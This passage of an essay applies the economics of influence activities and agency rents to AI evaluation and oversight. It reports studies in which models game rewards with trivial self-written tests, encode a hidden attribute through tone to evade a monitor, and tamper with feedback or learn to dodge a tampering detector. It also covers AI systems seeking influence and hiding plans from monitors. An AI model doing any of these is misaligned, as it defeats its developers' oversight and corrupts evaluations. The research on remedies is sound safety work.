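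The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Work that takes a person a lot of effort evidently takes these systems very little. Listeners were also poor at discounting what they heard, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up.

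Still, a changed opinion about policy isn't necessarily a mistake. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. But the fading does little to protect evaluation, since a grader usually gives a verdict within minutes.

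Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found, more reassuringly, that talking to a chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposing leanings closer together. About 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The chatbot was sycophantic by ordinary standards, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together among those who chatted than among those who didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

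Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the advice outweighed the flattery. Where a task had a correct answer, the chatbot made people somewhat more accurate. This fits Milgrom and Roberts' concession that influence sometimes helps. But participants discounted the flattery only partly. Full discounting would have cancelled any extra flattery, yet people moved less towards the middle when the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic. Even the more sycophantic version didn't push people further apart than no chat at all.

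The results are less reassuring for personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people discuss real conflicts and found that sycophantic AI left them surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. Conlon and Schwardmann object that Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic AI with one designed to avoid sycophancy, so the result doesn't show whether people would have done better without any AI.

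For the theory of influence, the important difference is what the system stands to gain. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study gained nothing if a participant gave more money to a stranger. But a grader's verdict determines an AI system's reward, so a closer comparison is Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders, who were trying to bring about a particular outcome. Wen and colleagues' study is closer still, and its evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained. So for graders who can't check the facts, bad decisions are probably the main loss. Milgrom and Roberts' broader theory allows for this, but Powell's baseline model is a poor guide to it.

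To measure how much discounting helps, researchers could give evaluators tasks with known answers and tell half of the evaluators how the system was trained. If the informed evaluators approved no more wrong answers from the trained system than from an untrained one, and still recognized the right ones, discounting would be working and most of the loss would be wasted effort.

### What agency theory can predict

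The economist Robin Hanson and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano have disagreed about a broader version of this question. Agency theory is the economic study of how one party, the principal, gets another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The principal can't monitor the agent perfectly, so the agent can often keep something extra for itself, which economists call an agency rent.

Christiano described a future that goes wrong in two ways. AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and some systems come to seek influence for its own sake, which could end in open conflict with humans. Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents. He put the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the many cases economists have already studied.

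Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that agency theory neither supports Christiano's scenario nor counts against it. Christiano told them that the scenario didn't require unusually high rents. He said ordinary rents would let AI systems accumulate resources, and the main loss would come later, when the systems used those resources for purposes outside any task people had given them. Agency models estimate how much an agent can take, but they don't cover what it does afterwards. Carlier and Davidson also found the existing models too sensitive to their assumptions, and too far removed from AI, to predict how large the rents would be, though they thought new models might do better.

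Hanson replied that critics can make the same complaint about the assumptions of any theory in any field. He also disagreed with Carlier and Davidson about models in which the principal fails to imagine some of the agent's possible actions, as people might with a far more intelligent machine. Economists had told Carlier and Davidson that such models teach little because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. Hanson answered that the conclusions of supply and demand models follow just as directly, and those models are still useful.

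Hanson's burden of proof seems fair for the part of the problem that resembles ordinary delegation, including a grader deciding whether to accept an answer. Carlier and Davidson's point about what happens afterwards also applies to influence activities. In Powell's model, the loss is capped because the managers can always ignore the evidence. Similarly, a developer who distrusts an evaluation can decline to release the system. After release, however, the loss depends on what the system does with the access it has gained, which Powell's model does not include.

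## Whether the organizational remedies work for AI

An evaluator who cannot tell how much to discount an AI system's claims may still be able to stop the system from gaining by trying to influence the evaluator. Firms try to prevent the same kind of gain with rules, barriers, pay and corporate boundaries. How well these remedies work is uncertain even in firms, because the available data fit more than one explanation.

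### Evidence from firms

Powell cites a 2009 paper by Julie Wulf for the example of division managers who lobby headquarters for larger budgets. Lobbying alone doesn't show that a rigid rule is the right response. Powell attributes the poor performance in Bloom and Van Reenen's survey to internal conflict rather than to the rigid practices that accompany it, and that reading would support such rules.

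The earlier worked example shows how the survey's correlation could mislead a consultant. A firm whose managers disagree mildly (Δ = 1) listens to the evidence and loses 0.53, while a firm with more disagreement (Δ = 2) ignores the evidence and loses 1.0. The consultant might blame the second firm's larger loss on its ignoring the evidence, but listening to it would raise that loss to 1.375.

To test Powell's claim, researchers would have to persuade a random selection of rigid firms to relax their rules, which would be slow and expensive. The equivalent experiment is much easier with AI, because researchers can train the same model twice, with and without the remedy.

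### Closing the door on graders

An organization loses little by promoting or assigning people by seniority when it doesn't care much about the decision, as when an airline decides which attendant works which flight. In grading, a rule that ignored the answers' content would be useless, because the developer badly needs to know which answer is better. The developer can, however, hide part of a system's output from the grader.

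OpenAI does this with the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. If graders also scored the reasoning, training would favour reasoning that looked innocent. In September 2026 OpenAI therefore recommended withholding the reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

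The monitor can then get fairly honest information because its findings don't affect the reward, though they may still affect training in other ways. OpenAI also recommended alerts that automatically pause a run when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour. If developers then abandon or change the runs that set off alerts, the surviving systems will include some that hide their plans better. This pressure towards concealment is much weaker than the pressure from a reward at every step, but keeping the monitor's findings out of the reward doesn't remove it.

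Graders can also be shown a model's reasoning by accident, as happened in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Hiding the reasoning from graders has a drawback too, since a grader that sees only the answer may reward a correct one that the system reached by cheating.

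Another kind of closed door keeps reviewers from seeing one another's verdicts. Zilong Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulated a group in which one AI agent proposes a decision, three others review it, and the majority wins. Each agent alone is wrong 10% of the time. Wang varied how often a reviewer simply copies the decision it has been shown:

| | No copying | Reviewers copy 80% of the time |
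|---|---|---|
| All reviewers agree with the proposer | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| All reviewers approve a wrong proposal | 10.1% | 59.6% |
| The majority decides wrongly | 3.52% | 9.64% |

The error rate stays at 3.52% when reviewers commit to a verdict before seeing the proposer's, however strong their tendency to copy. Blind review takes slightly more resources to run, and it doesn't help if reviewers wouldn't have copied anyway. It also can't remove mistakes that the agents share, such as those from having the same training. Wang shows that in a group of one proposer and one reviewer, copying and shared mistakes can produce identical voting records, so a developer who sees suspiciously frequent agreement can't tell from the votes whether blind review would help.

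These results follow from the assumptions, since Wang invented the parameters and defined copying as something that blinding prevents. His simulated reviewers also learn nothing useful from the proposer's decision, so the simulation leaves out the main loss that Milgrom and Roberts associate with restricting communication, which is that decision makers miss useful information.

That information can include how to judge the work. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who doesn't know that a useful measure exists and an agent who does. The agent can hide the measure but can't lie about it. It gains by revealing measures that single out its hardest tasks, because the evaluator will then pay more for them, and by concealing measures that single out its easiest ones. A university, for example, might tell a government funder how many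 low-income students it enrols but not how much it expects from private donors. So an evaluator who invites suggestions about evaluation will get useful ones, but mostly ones that suit the party making them.

### Rewarding results or rewarding plans

A firm can promote people for their output instead of their credentials, which helps as long as output is harder to fake. AI developers do something similar when they reward answers they can check, as Wen and colleagues did by rewarding actual correctness. But rewarding output works poorly if employees keep their own sales records, and an AI system may likewise be able to interfere with the check.

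In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by having a language model write the tests for its own code. The model first wrote test cases and earned a reward if they were correct, whether or not they covered the whole coding problem. It then wrote a program and earned a second reward if the program passed those tests.

Suppose that trivial tests and thorough tests both earn a reward of 1 for correctness, and the program passes all the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as immediate ones, so trivial tests earn 2 in total, thorough tests earn 1.6, and the model learns to write trivial tests.

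MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and it assigns credit differently:

1. The system takes one action, such as writing the tests.
2. An overseer scores the action, taking into account how useful it looks for the rest of the task. The overseer has to predict this without observing what the system does next.
3. Training strengthens or weakens the action according to that score alone and ignores all later rewards.

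In the example, both kinds of test now earn 1, so the model has no reason to prefer trivial ones. An overseer who also valued coverage would give it a reason to prefer thorough ones.

The results matched this reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that scored well on them but badly on high-quality tests the model hadn't written. MONA produced better programs, though they scored lower on the model's own tests. The starting point was somewhat artificial because the model already coded well, so the researchers had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for learning.

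In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's decisions became much less accurate. The MONA model's decisions did not change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

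The monitor does not seem to have taught the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.

MONA depends on the overseer predicting consequences instead of observing them. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions of a separate, unchanging copy of the model, the system learned to influence that copy through tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned. Consulting better forecasters can cause a similar problem. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden signal, correctly forecast a high reward and not disclose why. The overseer would then have an agency problem with the forecasters as well.

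MONA is an odd remedy under the theory of influence, because Milgrom and Roberts' firm shifts weight from credentials to output, while MONA shifts it from outcomes to how good a plan looks. It is like paying an architect when the client approves her plans, rather than by the value of the finished building, because she could choose the surveyor who values it. This makes sense if the valuation is easier to corrupt than the client's judgment. Under MONA, the system no longer benefits from rigging later evaluations, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can still gain by making the overseer think an action will turn out well, and that MONA does not prevent sycophancy.

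MONA also gives up good ideas that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they expected developers to be able to detect and correct.

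### Separating the action from the feedback

An earlier method also trained systems on immediate approval, but protected the approval from tampering. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the system choose two actions independently, carry out one, and ask for feedback on the other.

Suppose a system works half the time and tampers half the time. The overseer gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the system receives at that moment. If the system gets feedback on the action it took, tampering scores 10 and working scores 1. With decoupling, the extra 10 arrives half the time whichever action the system asks about, which adds 5 to each action's average score. Working then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so training favours working.

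Uesato and colleagues prove a general version of this result for tampering that changes every score by the same amount, but the proof doesn't cover a system that can raise the score for one particular action. They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the system collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the system's feedback, and the system could change that feedback by moving the blocks. They tried each approval method with two learning algorithms, so the rows for those methods have two figures.

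| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18%, 26% | 13.4, 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6%, 12% | 13.7, 11.9 |
| Feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Feedback out of reach, with the penalty | 2% | 14.4 |

Immediate approval accounted for much of the reduction in tampering, and decoupling brought tampering close to the level of a system that had nothing to gain from it. The approval came from a program that could already do the task well. A human overseer would make mistakes that this experiment leaves out, including letting the system persuade them.

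### Indifference and penalties

Firms can make employees care less about a decision, as Japanese firms did with lifetime employment and small wage differences. Reinforcement learning can make little use of this remedy, because a system that earned the same reward for every answer would learn nothing. MONA comes closest, since the system's reward for an action depends on the current evaluation but not on later ones.

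Penalties for detected reward hacking instead give a system more to lose. OpenAI's recommendations of September 2026 include having graders penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. Uesato and colleagues' results show how this can fail. Their detector caught all the tampering by a system that hadn't trained against it. But a system that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered in 46% of episodes without being detected. Overall, it tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% without the penalty, but this isn't clearly worse because results varied widely between runs of standard training. More generally, penalties for detected misbehaviour can teach a system to conceal it, as Farquhar and colleagues warn.

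Financial incentives are a last resort in firms partly because they are expensive. That reason doesn't apply to AI training, where a developer can add a penalty without paying wages. But there may be another reason to leave penalties until last. Adding the penalty reduced tampering from 6% to 2% when the feedback was out of reach and tampering brought no benefit, but it didn't help when tampering brought a large benefit. This suggests removing the benefit of tampering first and then penalizing any tampering that remains, although a single experiment in a simple environment can't establish this as a rule.

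### Rival advisers

In a 1986 paper, Milgrom and Roberts asked when a decision maker can rely on people who care about the outcome. Wang and colleagues credit the paper with introducing this problem in work on persuasion games. In its example, a seller can inform a buyer about a product's quality. If the seller can withhold facts but not lie, a wary buyer will assume the worst about anything missing, so the seller does better to disclose it. But the buyer has to know what to ask about and what the seller wants. Competition can make up for a less wary buyer, because a rival has good reason to supply whatever the first seller left out.

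The AI counterpart is debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may know far less than either, chooses between them. The 1986 argument supports debate when the judge can check the debaters' claims, such as a quotation from a document or a step in a proof, but supports it much less when they can invent facts. In the code reviews by Smith and colleagues, overseers accepted made-up claims about how the software would be used. A rival could have pointed out that the requesting agent had no way of knowing this. But if the rival had also invented an account, the overseer would have had no way to choose between them. Choosing by impression is risky, since Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners were poor at noticing inaccurate claims.

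The debaters must also really disagree. Two copies of one model may share the same mistake. Wang included copying in his simulation because other researchers had observed sycophancy among AI systems in debates. A judge who expects rivals to expose each other's errors could easily take their agreement for confirmation.

Debate also takes up the judge's time and encourages both sides to spend effort on persuasion. Milgrom and Roberts, in their chapter for Alt and Shepsle, count litigation as an influence cost for this reason. They argue that American courts had become more open to novel legal arguments, and that this drew talented people into lawsuits. AI advocates are cheaper than lawyers, but a human judge still has to read their arguments.

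### Evaluators outside the developer

A firm may spin off an unprofitable subsidiary partly to stop its managers lobbying headquarters to cover their losses. Milgrom and Roberts illustrate the opposite move, an acquisition, with Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff. Houston had been paying key people large bonuses, and a Tenneco executive said the company had to apply "the same standard of compensation to everyone".

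Milgrom and Roberts think the likely cause was a mixture of misjudgment at headquarters and pressure from other divisions that envied Houston's pay. Tenneco's resolution couldn't prevent either, because Tenneco still had the authority to intervene. This is one case, chosen as an illustration, and acquisitions fail for many reasons, but it shows why a promise of independence is hard to rely on.

AI developers face a similar difficulty when they judge their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of development or use. Everyone involved belongs to OpenAI or the OpenAI Foundation. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the foundation's board may oversee them.

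In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access.

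Apollo's terms show how much authority OpenAI has kept. Six people will work inside the company for four months, examining whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

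These terms make interference visible but don't prevent it, which still gives readers more protection than Houston's employees had. There is a case for admitting evaluators on such terms, because outsiders would see only what the developer publishes. But evaluators who work inside depend on OpenAI's staff for explanations and may hope for another contract after the four months. Both give OpenAI some influence over them.

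The boundary also does little to limit influence from the AI system itself. An independent evaluator doesn't share the developer's interest in a favourable result, but she may have to read the same persuasive answers as the developer's own graders. Apollo will examine, among other claims, the claim that a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion, so Apollo's independent assessment depends partly on whether that reasoning is still honest after training.
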